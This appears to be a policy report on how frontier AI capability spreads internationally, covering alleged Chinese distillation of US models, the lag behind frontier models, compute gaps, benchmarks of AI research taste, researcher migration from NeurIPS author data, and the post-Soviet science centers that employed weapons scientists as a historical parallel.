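Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, has caused the most friction between governments. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports Reuters' review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents about the practice. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual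 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to companies short of chips because they pay once for an expensive answer and can reuse it. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies alleged that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) since 2024. They also alleged that the companies had spread their requests over many providers to avoid detection, and that the Chinese government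 probably knew. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations described it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since American officials would rather blame copying than concede that Chinese labs are good, and people close to those labs want them to get the credit. The documents Reuters found show that distillation is common in China, but not how much capability it added.

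Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, offers some indirect evidence about what distillation can copy. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best public American models in one set of coding tests, but it did much worse at exploiting software vulnerabilities. According to The Decoder, this uneven record supports the allegations. Presumably the reasoning is that distillation copies only selected skills, and American companies guard their models' hacking skills more closely than their coding skills. But the US government's testing center, CAISI, based its cyber estimate for Kimi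 K3 on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and Moonshot may have spent less effort on hacking.

The dispute matters for talent policy. If the American official is right, keeping every engineer from moving to Beijing would do little to widen the gap. If the other two are right, skilled engineers deserve more of the credit, but they didn't necessarily learn their trade in an American lab.

Theft is harder to assess because successful thieves don't disclose what they took. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged a software engineer who had worked at Google with taking trade secrets about AI and passing them to two companies in China. Recruitment and theft are hard to tell apart in that case. Stolen weights would give a rival a working model immediately, which no recruit could do, but the rival would still have to learn how to build the next one.

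### How far behind are the followers?

Together, all the routes have kept the best open-weight and Chinese models within months of the frontier. By Raschka's count, the leading open-weight model on December 3, 2026, was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights a month before. It grows daily until a better open-weight model is released, so any estimate depends on its date.

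Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have lagged the frontier by an average of about four months since January 2026. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Government testers have tended to give somewhat longer estimates. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for open models, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. These figures all compare models that anyone can use or test. If the leading labs hold back stronger models for longer than their rivals do, the real gap is larger.

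Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in Raschka's ranking, was 177 days behind the frontier, about three months further back than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon can recruit from every lab in Silicon Valley and faces no export controls. It may have been aiming for a cheap model rather than the best one, but access to talent was evidently not enough to put it ahead of Moonshot.

A short lag also limits what any restriction on movement could achieve. If rivals reach a given level of performance four to eight months after the leader while some researchers are moving between them, stopping the movement would presumably lengthen the lag, but nobody can tell from the lag alone whether it would add a week or a year.

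### Know-how yields less without chips

Computing power and know-how are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. To a first approximation, what a lab learns in a month is the computing power it uses for experiments multiplied by how much its researchers learn from each unit. Suppose a recruit makes experiments 5 percent more efficient. That is worth another 50,000 chips to a lab with a million, but only 500 to a lab with 10,000. This helps explain why the richest labs can pay so much for people.

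Skill can also substitute for chips up to a point. A lab with a tenth of its rival's computing power could keep up if its researchers learned ten times as much from each experiment. But that would be very hard, particularly when the rival has good researchers too.

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in November 2026, gives a concrete measure of the difference in chips. Cottier and Bye examined satellite images of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China. They estimated from the cooling equipment how much electricity the computers could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were there. Their estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest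 AI data center in the world, has about 14 times the 81,000 estimate. Even at the top of the interval, Horinger would have about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

A comparison of two sites is weak evidence about national totals, because China could have many more medium-sized ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents by counting chips and about 2.8 million by counting the work they do. Epoch AI attributes roughly that much to OpenAI and Anthropic together, although the dates may not match exactly. Chinese production won't close the gap soon, since Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's current output of computing power is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

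A shortage of good chips can hold back a skilled team. DeepSeek had much the same researchers who had built V3 and R1, but SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei's chips delayed the training of its next model. Still, Chinese developers are only months behind the frontier with much less computing power, so distillation, published research and good engineering must make up for a large part of the difference.

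### Are human experts losing value?

AI models now do part of the work that made frontier researchers scarce. *TasteVal*, published in October 2026, tests how well models design experiments and interpret the results, a skill that Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) call experimental research taste. Its eight new tasks cover subjects such as choosing training data or making a model resistant to hostile prompts. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a separate AI agent, the same in every run, writes the code, carries out the experiment and reports back. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip.

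Twenty-four human experts, recruited from organizations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, worked with the same coding agent and limits. At least two attempted each task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt at each task. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight tasks. A run cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

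The efficiency of the best models, meaning how quickly they reach a good answer, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before then. The quality of their final results, regardless of the computing power used, has doubled about every 14.6 months, and there is no sign yet that this rate is accelerating too.

The tasks suit AI well because they use one chip, give quick feedback and have a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The best humans measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. An AI model sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and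 found none with a newly invented component. The human submissions had none either, so this is better evidence about the tasks than about whether humans or AI models are more original.

TasteVal also leaves out the choice of what to work on. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer to measuring it. The model sees 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. The best model in the original test picked the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. These scores measure agreement with researchers' opinions, because nobody carried out all the proposals to see which was better in each pair.

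These results could mean that frontier AI depends on fewer people. A company that can buy good experimental judgment for a few hundred dollars has less reason to poach an expert. Capability would then spread mainly through access to models, and a government worried about proliferation would do better to watch who can use the strongest models. Open-weight models would spread research skill too, perhaps a few months behind the strongest models, as with their other abilities.

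AI agents could also make the few remaining researchers more important. Once agents run the experiments, people still choose the problems, decide which results to believe and allocate the chips. Someone who directs a million chips has far more influence than someone running her own experiments. Losing that person to a rival would also do more damage, because she would know which directions had paid off. Because the leading labs have unreleased models, experience of organizing research around them is another thing a competitor can't buy.

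The first reading seems right for people who mostly run experiments, and the second for the small group who decide what to try. Labs still pay as if the second were true. But neither benchmark tested experts working with AI, although much of the research is now done that way, and the division between the two groups may not last. If efficiency on TasteVal kept doubling every three months, the best model a year later would be about 37 times as efficient as the best human attempts. That is a naive extrapolation from eight small tasks, and AI may improve more slowly at choosing problems. Still, a policy designed around today's few hundred key researchers could be out of date within a couple of years.

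### The missing measurement

No study isolates the share of frontier capability that moves with researchers when they change labs. Career histories show who went where, and benchmarks show how quickly trailing labs catch up. A lab that hires from the leader is usually also buying chips, reading the leader's papers and perhaps distilling its models, so a simple comparison of the lab before and after the hire would wrongly attribute the effects of all of these to the recruit.

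A better study would need dated records of moves, including which part of the training process each recruit had worked on. It would also need the receiving lab's experiment logs, which would show how much computing power the lab used to reach a fixed score before and after the recruit arrived. Researchers could then compare the parts of the process the recruit knew with the parts she didn't, much as the study of émigré chemists compared fields of technology. Delays that neither employer chose, such as a slow visa decision, would help separate the recruit's effect from the lab's general growth.

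The labs already hold most of this information but have little reason to publish it, since proof that a recruit had made a model much better would help a former employer that was considering a lawsuit. An outside auditor with confidential access could examine it, or a government could ask for it. Interviews would be cheaper. Much of what historians know about tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons comes from interviewing the designers, and many of the people who built the first frontier models are still working.

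## Where are top AI researchers going?

No government or company publishes a count of the frontier researchers who change country. The nearest substitute is to trace the people who write papers for NeurIPS, the largest and most prestigious AI conference, which accepts about a quarter of submissions. A think tank that has since closed did this for the 2019 and 2022 conferences. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, September 2026) used the same method for the 2025 conference and found that more of the researchers it traced now work in China than in the United States.

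### The Carnegie count

The 2025 NeurIPS conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of them from their first degree to their current employer. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the data came from OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions, where researchers enter their own career histories. AI tools processed the data, and people checked the results.

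The country of a researcher's undergraduate degree is a proxy for origin, so "Chinese-origin" means that someone went to university in China, and a Chinese citizen who went to an American college counts as American. The exact percentages below come from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* and the Korean newspaper 헤럴드경제's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026).

| | 2022 | 2025 |
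|---|---|---|
| Authors working in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Authors working in the United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Authors of Chinese origin | 46.3% | 57.4% |
| Authors of US origin | 19.8% | 13.3% |
| Chinese-origin authors working in China | 56.6% | 68.7% |
| Chinese-origin authors working in the United States | 31.8% | 21.2% |

Other counts differ slightly. Sheehan and Zhuang, writing for the Carnegie Endowment nine months earlier, put the 2022 shares at 42 percent for the United States and 28 percent for China, which would mean the American share fell by 8 points instead of 12. The Economist analyzed a random sample of 600 papers from the 2025 conference, written by almost 4,000 researchers, and found that 37 percent of the researchers were in Chinese organizations and 32 percent in American ones. China leads in both 2025 counts, but the size of its lead is uncertain by a couple of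 points.

### Did China's researchers come home?

A simple calculation suggests that the large rise in the number of researchers working in China does not mean that many have returned from abroad. The share of all authors who are of Chinese origin and work in China equals the share of Chinese origin multiplied by the fraction of those people who work there. This was 26 percent in 2022 (0.46 × 0.57) and 39 percent in 2025 (0.57 × 0.69). Researchers from other countries who work in China add only about one percentage point in each year.

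About 7 points of the 13-point rise come from the growing share of authors who trained in China, and about 6 from the growing share of those graduates who work there. Each figure is the effect of changing one factor while holding the other at its average for 2022 and 2025. Using either year's value instead of the average moves each figure by less than a point. So about half of China's gain would have happened even if its graduates had been as likely to work abroad in 2025 as in 2022.

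The size of China's university system helps explain why so many top AI researchers studied there as undergraduates. China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese report on an article by Ma. In The Economist's sample, nine of the ten universities where the most authors had earned their undergraduate degrees were Chinese.

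The other 6 points include returnees, but the Carnegie figures can't show how many, because someone who earned a first degree in Beijing, spent ten years in California and then returned looks the same in these data as someone who never left.

The Economist also looked at where the Chinese-origin authors did their graduate studies. By 2025 about three fifths had continued their studies in China. Of those who had earned graduate degrees abroad, 28 percent had returned, up from 12 percent in 2019. If the other two fifths all earned graduate degrees abroad, returnees were about 11 percent of the Chinese-origin group (0.40 × 0.28). Since 68 percent of the group worked in China, roughly one in six of those working there was a returnee.

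In 2019, only about a third of Chinese-origin authors worked in China. The 2025 figures imply that about 95 percent of those who did all their studies in China also worked there. If that was already true in 2019, about three quarters of Chinese-origin authors that year had studied abroad, and about 9 percent had studied abroad and returned. The share working in China doubled in six years, but by this estimate the share who were returnees rose by only about two points, because far fewer people went abroad even as those who did became much more likely to return.

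These estimates are crude because the published figures are rounded and some authors have no graduate degree. The number of returnees has grown with the conference, though their share has barely changed. But a mass return probably doesn't explain China's rise. If none of the returnees had gone back, Chinese organizations would still have had about 31 percent of the authors in The Economist's sample.

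Most of China's AI researchers never left the country, which limits what any policy on movement could do. Even a rule that stopped every foreign-trained researcher from returning would not affect that majority.

### The flow to America

The United States still attracts far more researchers than it loses. In the 2025 data, 2,300 researchers of other origins worked there and 155 of US origin worked elsewhere, a net gain of 2,145. China had a net loss of 1,729 and had attracted only 118 researchers from other countries, although *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes its new visa for scientists and lucrative research grants.

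For every American-origin researcher working in China, 30 Chinese-origin researchers worked in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. This ratio compares where people took their first degree with where they work now, so it reflects decades of migration. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) misleadingly presents it as a count of moves in each direction. A Chinese scientist who goes home after an American doctorate is no longer counted in the United States, but is not added to the count of American-origin researchers in China. The ratio is therefore good evidence that Americans rarely go to work in China, but weak evidence about whether Chinese researchers return.

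Chinese-origin researchers became less likely to work in the United States, but their share of the researchers working there rose by 4 points, to about 36 percent, because the Chinese-origin group grew so quickly. Chinese-origin researchers in the United States fell from 14.7 percent of all authors in 2022 (0.463 × 0.318) to 12.2 percent in 2025 (0.574 × 0.212). That drop accounts for only 2.5 of the 12 points that the United States lost. Much of the rest comes from the shrinking share of authors who took their first degree in the United States.

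Following the same people over time is a better way to find out whether Chinese researchers already in the United States stay there. Sheehan and Zhuang started with the 675 researchers in the sample from the 2019 conference, 100 of whom were of Chinese origin and worked at American institutions. In late 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten were in China, and three were in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or held postdoctoral posts.

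The study covers only 100 people, so chance alone means the true rate of return to China could be anywhere from about 5 to 18 percent. They were also established in the United States before its relations with China became much worse, and later arrivals may behave differently. Among a broader group, Chinese nationals with American doctorates in science and engineering, the share who leave within five years has probably almost doubled, though most still stay. According to SCCEI, more than nine in ten of those who graduated in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later, compared with about 83 percent of more recent graduates.

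Researchers have reasons to choose either the United States or China. Skillen reports in *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* that Silicon Valley often pays double or triple what big Chinese technology companies offer. But one academic interviewed in the article describes a "bamboo ceiling" that holds back Asian staff in American workplaces. Returnees to China told The Economist that they had good jobs, interesting work and family nearby, though some complained of long hours and fierce competition. Suspicion in the United States has also affected where researchers go. In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

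Visa rules matter too, but their latest effects may not yet appear in these data. As IANS notes, many researchers in the Carnegie sample probably decided to study or work in America several years ago. A drop in doctoral students arriving in 2026 would take years to show up among conference authors.

### Conference authors and frontier staff

Conference papers are a poor guide to who builds frontier models. The Economist notes that Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and that Chinese companies' open release of their models may encourage them to publish. In America, leading researchers increasingly work in secretive labs. A researcher who leaves an American university for Anthropic and stops publishing is no longer counted in conference data, despite still working in the country.

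The ranking of institutions fits this explanation. In 2022 Google had more NeurIPS authors than any other institution, and Microsoft and Meta were also in the top ten. By 2025 Google had fallen to seventh, behind Peking University, Tsinghua and four other universities, and Microsoft and Meta had dropped out of the top ten, 헤럴드경제 reports. A shortage of researchers is very unlikely to explain Google's fall. Some of the American decline is therefore probably a decline in publishing, though no one has measured how much.

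Many of the authors are also students. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, which covers the 2022 edition, records the highest degree an author has earned or is still pursuing. Digital Science, a data company, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. But The Economist reports that 47 percent of China's researchers are students, compared with about 30 percent in the West. Students may become excellent engineers, but few have led a large training run.

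Evidence on the frontier labs is thin. The Economist found that 15 percent of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. That list includes people in marketing and design, so the share among researchers may be higher. When Meta set up its superintelligence lab in 2025, half of the lab's researchers were from China, according to a leaked staff list. These figures suggest that American labs depend heavily on Chinese talent, but they don't measure how many people leave those labs for China each year, which is the number that matters most for proliferation.

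### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek is unusually easy to study because its papers list nearly everyone who worked on them. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) covers the researchers listed on its first five papers, using records from OpenAlex, a public catalog of research. Zegart and Johnston's June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a Stanford think tank, covers seven papers and 356 authors.

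Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145, or 53.5 percent, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Eighty had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, and most of them are now in China. They are also the company's most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations. Among all the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China. Thirteen had spent at least five years in the United States, and most of them returned too.

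These figures can't support Zegart and Johnston's conclusion that the United States has failed to retain researchers. The sample consists of people who wrote papers for a Chinese company, so most of them were bound to be in China. A Chinese researcher who earned a doctorate at Stanford and then joined Google would not be in it. The right way to estimate how many researchers leave is to start with people in the United States and follow them over time, as Sheehan and Zhuang did.

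OpenAlex also seems to confuse some people who share a name. The 2025 study listed 15 authors as currently working in the United States, at employers including the drug company Otsuka and Boston Children's Hospital. A hospital is an unlikely employer for a DeepSeek engineer. If OpenAlex has merged different people's records, it has credited some authors with foreign careers they never had, and the share who never left China is probably higher than 53.5 percent. The Economist found that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model held a degree from outside China.

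Of the 49 authors with American affiliations in the first study, 31 had spent only one year in the United States. The 49 were affiliated with 65 institutions in 26 states, including public universities and medical centers. A year at a university is not equivalent to a job at a frontier lab, so DeepSeek looks more like a product of Chinese universities than of know-how taken from American labs. American work may still have contributed in other ways, through distillation and published research.

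### Two kinds of returnee

Averages can hide the importance of a few individuals. The ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went to China included two start-up founders, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, graduated from Tsinghua in 2015 and earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he was the lead author of widely cited papers. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that makes the Kimi models and has since raised more than a billion dollars.

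Yang was only one departure out of 100, but he founded a new frontier developer, Moonshot. He is the best available example of a returnee who changed the competition. His return is hard to call a leak, though, because he trained at a university and published his influential work openly. Nobody can know whether Moonshot would exist if he had stayed in Pittsburgh, but China had plenty of other engineers and investors who wanted to build such a company.

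Yao Shunyu was a prominent researcher at OpenAI before he joined the Chinese technology company Tencent, KrASIA reports. His move is closer to the kind that worries governments. One case isn't enough to tell how common such moves are, and the public record doesn't show what Tencent gained from this one.

Chinese companies are trying to recruit more AI researchers. Ant Group, Taobao and the video company Kuaishou all had recruiting booths at NeurIPS. The Economist reports that the Chinese government's Qiming Plan offers researchers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. Those salaries are modest compared with pay at American labs, so the plan probably appeals more to academics than to senior staff at frontier labs.

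There is some evidence that returnees are increasingly the stronger scientists. In the study of chemistry, physics and the life sciences that SCCEI summarizes, the likelihood of return for the top half of Chinese scientists in America rose by about 3 percentage points relative to the bottom half between 2003 and 2022. But almost all of the change came from chemistry, and the study did not cover computer science.

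Researchers also continue to leave China after doing important work there. He Kaiming helped develop ResNet at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing. Most generative AI models now draw on this way of training very deep neural networks. He is now a professor at MIT and works for Google DeepMind, according to 凤凰网.

### Europe, India, South Korea, Singapore and the Gulf

China and the United States employ three quarters of the researchers in the Carnegie sample, and no other country comes close. Europe, counted separately from Britain, employs 6.9 percent, and Britain 3.0 percent. The Carnegie Endowment found that Europe has become slightly more attractive as a place to work since 2022, but that Europe keeps only 60 percent of its own graduates, compared with 89 percent for the United States. ETH Zurich and Oxford have fallen out of the ranking of top institutions.

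India's share of authors by origin fell from 6.2 to 4.0 percent, and fewer of the Indian researchers now work in the United States. Few seem to work in India. Of the papers at the 2025 conference, The Economist counted only 28 with a lead author based in India, compared with 2,152 for China and 1,810 for the United States.

South Korea and Singapore did better. South Korea employs 4.7 percent of the sample and keeps 77 percent of its graduates, a higher rate than China's. Its leading technical university, KAIST, rose from 15th to third in the ranking of institutions. Singapore, a city of about six million people, employs 2.6 percent, nearly as many as Britain, and two of its universities are now in the top 20.

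The Economist counted only 28 lead authors in the United Arab Emirates and ten in Saudi Arabia, together less than 1 percent of the total. A Gulf government that wanted to build a frontier model would have to recruit most of its senior researchers from abroad, so restrictions on movement would probably affect it much more than they would affect China.

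## How did the science centers for Soviet weapons experts work?

In the early 1990s Western governments feared that Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea would make up for their lack of expertise by hiring Soviet weapons scientists, many of whom had suddenly lost most of their income. A Gulf state with AI ambitions might now recruit foreign researchers for the same reason. The science centers offered the Soviet scientists civilian research at home, through a system meant to get money to the right people without paying for more weapons.

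### The fear of 1992

The Soviet state treated its nuclear weapons scientists as an elite and kept them under close control. Staff at Chelyabinsk-70, one of its two nuclear design laboratories, could not travel abroad until 1987. After the collapse, their pay fell and the controls weakened. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup* warned that the KGB's control over the movement of military scientists had loosened, and that the press was full of reports of Iranian and Libyan recruiting.

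On February 14, 1992, the US secretary of state, James Baker, visited Chelyabinsk-70, which had never admitted an American. The Los Angeles Times' *Former Soviet Nuclear Lab Seeks U.S. Aid* reported that its best-paid scientists earned about 1,500 rubles a month, less than $15 at the tourist exchange rate. Baker told about a hundred scientists there that outlaw regimes might try to exploit their situation. The deputy director, Vladislav Nikitin, said that nobody had left and that he knew of no job offers from abroad. He thought talk of a brain drain was partly creating the problem. The scientific director, Yevgeny Avrorin, asked for money for interesting civilian projects, such as using controlled explosions to make industrial diamonds, rather than payments for doing nothing.

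By 1994, many scientists had turned down jobs in Iran, North Korea, Libya and elsewhere, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Program for Russia Atom Scientists to Start* (1994), and American officials doubted that they could hold out much longer. Conditions at the institutes were still bad in 1996, when the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) put a mid-level researcher's salary at about $100 a month, often paid months late. At the Ioffe Institute, a physics laboratory in St. Petersburg, salaries' share of spending had grown from 25 to 65 percent since 1991, while the share for research and equipment had fallen from at least 40 percent to 7 percent or less. The director thought the total budget was worth a twentieth of what it had been.

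Nobody knew how many weapons experts the problem involved. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by Congress's auditors, gives the science centers' estimate of 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists in the Soviet Union. For Russia alone, the National Research Council cites a core of 10,000 to 20,000 people in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons research, plus 40,000 to 50,000 others whose knowledge might interest a hostile state.

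### A slow start in Moscow

Germany first proposed an international fund for these scientists in 1991. The plan for a center in Russia came out of Baker's visit to Chelyabinsk-70, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Experts*. On November 27, 1992, the United States, Russia, Japan and the European Community signed an agreement to create the ISTC. Its main objective was to give weapons scientists and engineers "opportunities to redirect their talents to peaceful activities." It was also supposed to help solve technical problems in areas such as nuclear safety and environmental protection, support the move to a market economy, and bring the scientists into the international research community.

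The Russian parliament then held up the agreement for a year. According to the National Research Council, opponents said that diplomatic immunity would let the center's staff spy without fear of punishment, and that the center's auditing rights would open secret sites to foreigners. President Boris Yeltsin dissolved the parliament in the autumn of 1993, and that December the four parties signed a protocol that put the agreement into effect provisionally. The ISTC opened in March 1994, but parliament had still not approved the agreement four years later.

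During the delay, the founding governments sent staff to Moscow, found offices in an institute belonging to the Russian Ministry of Atomic Energy, and helped scientists prepare proposals, according to *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (Alessi and Lehman, 1998). The center's board could therefore approve projects for thousands of scientists at its first meeting.

### From proposal to payment

In one ISTC project, researchers at Arzamas-16, the other nuclear design laboratory, were developing a laser technique for detecting leaks from gas pipelines. They hoped that Gazprom, the Russian gas company, would become a customer. Such a proposal had to satisfy the Russian government, scientific reviewers and at least one foreign donor before anyone was paid.

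Under the ISTC's *Statute* (1994), any person, institution or government could apply, though scientists normally did so through their institutes. The application listed the participants and their expertise, the planned work, its cost, and any expected commercial results. The center's executive director had five days to send it to the government of the country where the work would take place. The project could not go ahead without that government's consent.

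The host government also certified that the applicants were weapons scientists, which the US State Department had no independent way to check. This gave Russia a good deal of control over whom foreigners could reach. As of 2001, four biological institutes under the Russian Ministry of Defense had never submitted a proposal, according to GAO.

Scientific advisers from each of the founding parties had 30 days to review a proposal and could each consult up to three experts. The board, on which all the parties sat, then had at least 45 days to consider it. In its two-year review, the center admitted that the advisers had soon found the 30-day deadline difficult or impossible to meet.

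Each donor chose which projects to fund with its own money. The US Departments of State, Defense and Energy reviewed about 1,000 proposals a year, with help from scientists at the American weapons laboratories. They considered scientific merit, the applying institute's dealings with countries such as Iran, and whether the results could have a military use. For example, they rejected a proposal for a rocket designed to launch several satellites at once because a similar rocket could launch several warheads. Before a board meeting in March 2001, the United States considered 148 proposals for the Moscow center, found 92 acceptable and funded 31.

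The ISTC set no minimum share of weapons scientists, but the United States did. In 1996 it required 60 percent of a project's staff to have weapons experience, according to the National Research Council. By 2001 the American reviewers wanted *senior* weapons scientists to make up at least half of the team, though they would share the cost of some projects that fell short. Alessi and Lehman explain that other scientists were welcome because the civilian research was often outside the weapons experts' fields.

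The center encouraged applicants to find a foreign collaborator. The pipeline team had Los Alamos as its collaborator, and by 2001 every project with American money had a partner in the United States or another Western country. Partners were supposed to visit, share results and sometimes do part of the research. But ISTC grants didn't cover their travel, and Russian scientists complained to the National Research Council that American partners had backed their proposals enthusiastically but then did little. Some foreign partners seem to have made only one short visit a year.

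Once the board approved a project, the center signed a contract with the institute. By 1998 the average project received about $320,000 and lasted 30 months. Most of the money went to the staff, and some paid for computers, laboratory supplies and travel to conferences. The institute could claim overhead of up to 10 percent of direct costs, not counting equipment and travel.

The center paid the scientists directly. They filled in timesheets, and their institute sent a financial report every quarter. After checking the report, the center deposited the money tax-free in each scientist's bank account. This kept the grants out of the institute's general budget, where new income tended to go toward overdue wages.

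GAO reports that senior weapons scientists received an average of $20 to $22 for each day they worked on a project, when the average wage was about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. The centers paid for no more than 220 days a year, so a full-time participant could earn up to about $4,800, but very few worked that many days. In 2000, three quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects worked 100 days or fewer, which would have earned them about $2,200 at most, and nearly half worked 50 days or fewer.

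Most participants therefore kept their jobs at the institute, and their contracts with the center did not forbid other research there, which in Russia could include nuclear weapons research. ISTC officials told critics that they aimed to make scientists less likely to sell their skills abroad and had never set out to stop all weapons work inside Russia.

Audits covered only the project. At least once during each project, an accountant and a technical specialist from the center spent a day at the institute, compared timesheets with the financial reports, and interviewed scientists in confidence. The Pentagon's contract auditors also did 84 audits in 1999 and 2000, and brought technical experts to 44 of them. Officials at the Ukrainian center said their most serious case was a scientist who charged for days he spent in the hospital and then paid the money back.

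The institutes got 20 to 35 days' notice of an inspection, which American officials conceded was long enough to hide a problem. They could also close off any part of the site that the project didn't use. Inspectors had no right to ask what a scientist did on days not spent on the project or after the grant ended. Donors might have learned more with stronger inspection rights, but Russia might not have agreed to them, and some staff at Arzamas-16 already suspected the visitors of looking for weapons secrets.

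### What the centers spent

The ISTC began with about $70 million, of which the United States gave $25 million, the European Union about $28 million and Japan $17 million. By March 2001 donors had put $283 million into its projects. The number of senior weapons scientists on American-funded projects, including those in Ukraine, rose from 114 in 1994 to 6,824 in 1999, then fell slightly. With money from all donors, the two centers had paid about 21,000 senior scientists by early 2001.

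Nuclear specialists received most of the early support. They made up 63 percent of the participating experts in 1995, compared with 16 percent from missile work and 7 percent from chemical and biological weapons combined. The National Research Council considered the 7 percent share too low for the threat.

WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* reports that the ISTC awarded more than $850 million in grants in its first 17 years, supporting over 2,700 projects and about 76,000 scientists. That is roughly $11,000 per person, including equipment and overhead.

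### Ukraine and the Energy Department

Three other programs worked alongside the ISTC.

| Program | First projects | Who ran it | How it used its money |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISTC, Moscow | 1994 | Russia and the donor governments | Research grants paid to individuals |
| STCU, Kyiv | 1995 | Ukraine and the donor governments | Research grants paid to individuals |
| Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention | 1994 | US Energy Department | Joint projects with American companies |
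| Nuclear Cities Initiative | 1999 | US Energy Department | Business development in closed cities |

The Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU) was a smaller copy of the ISTC. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine agreed to set it up in 1993, and the European Union took Sweden's place in 1998. Its agreement added one objective, helping to deal with the consequences of nuclear reactor accidents, which reflected the Chernobyl disaster. The STCU also funded work in Georgia and Uzbekistan. By March 2001 it had received $45 million for projects, mostly from the United States.

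Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP) tried to turn weapons scientists' skills into products. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) describes its aims as supplementing scientists' salaries in the short term and creating lasting private-sector jobs for them in the long term. The Energy Department approved a project only after an American company had joined it and agreed to share the cost. An American national laboratory then supervised the work.

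The laboratories' role was expensive. A 1999 audit found that less than 40 percent of IPP's project money was reaching institutes in the former Soviet Union, and the Energy Department later required at least 65 percent to go there. IPP had no treaty of its own exempting its payments from foreign taxes, so it sent them through the two science centers and an American foundation. By October 2007 it had 929 projects, including drafts and completed ones, at about 200 institutes.

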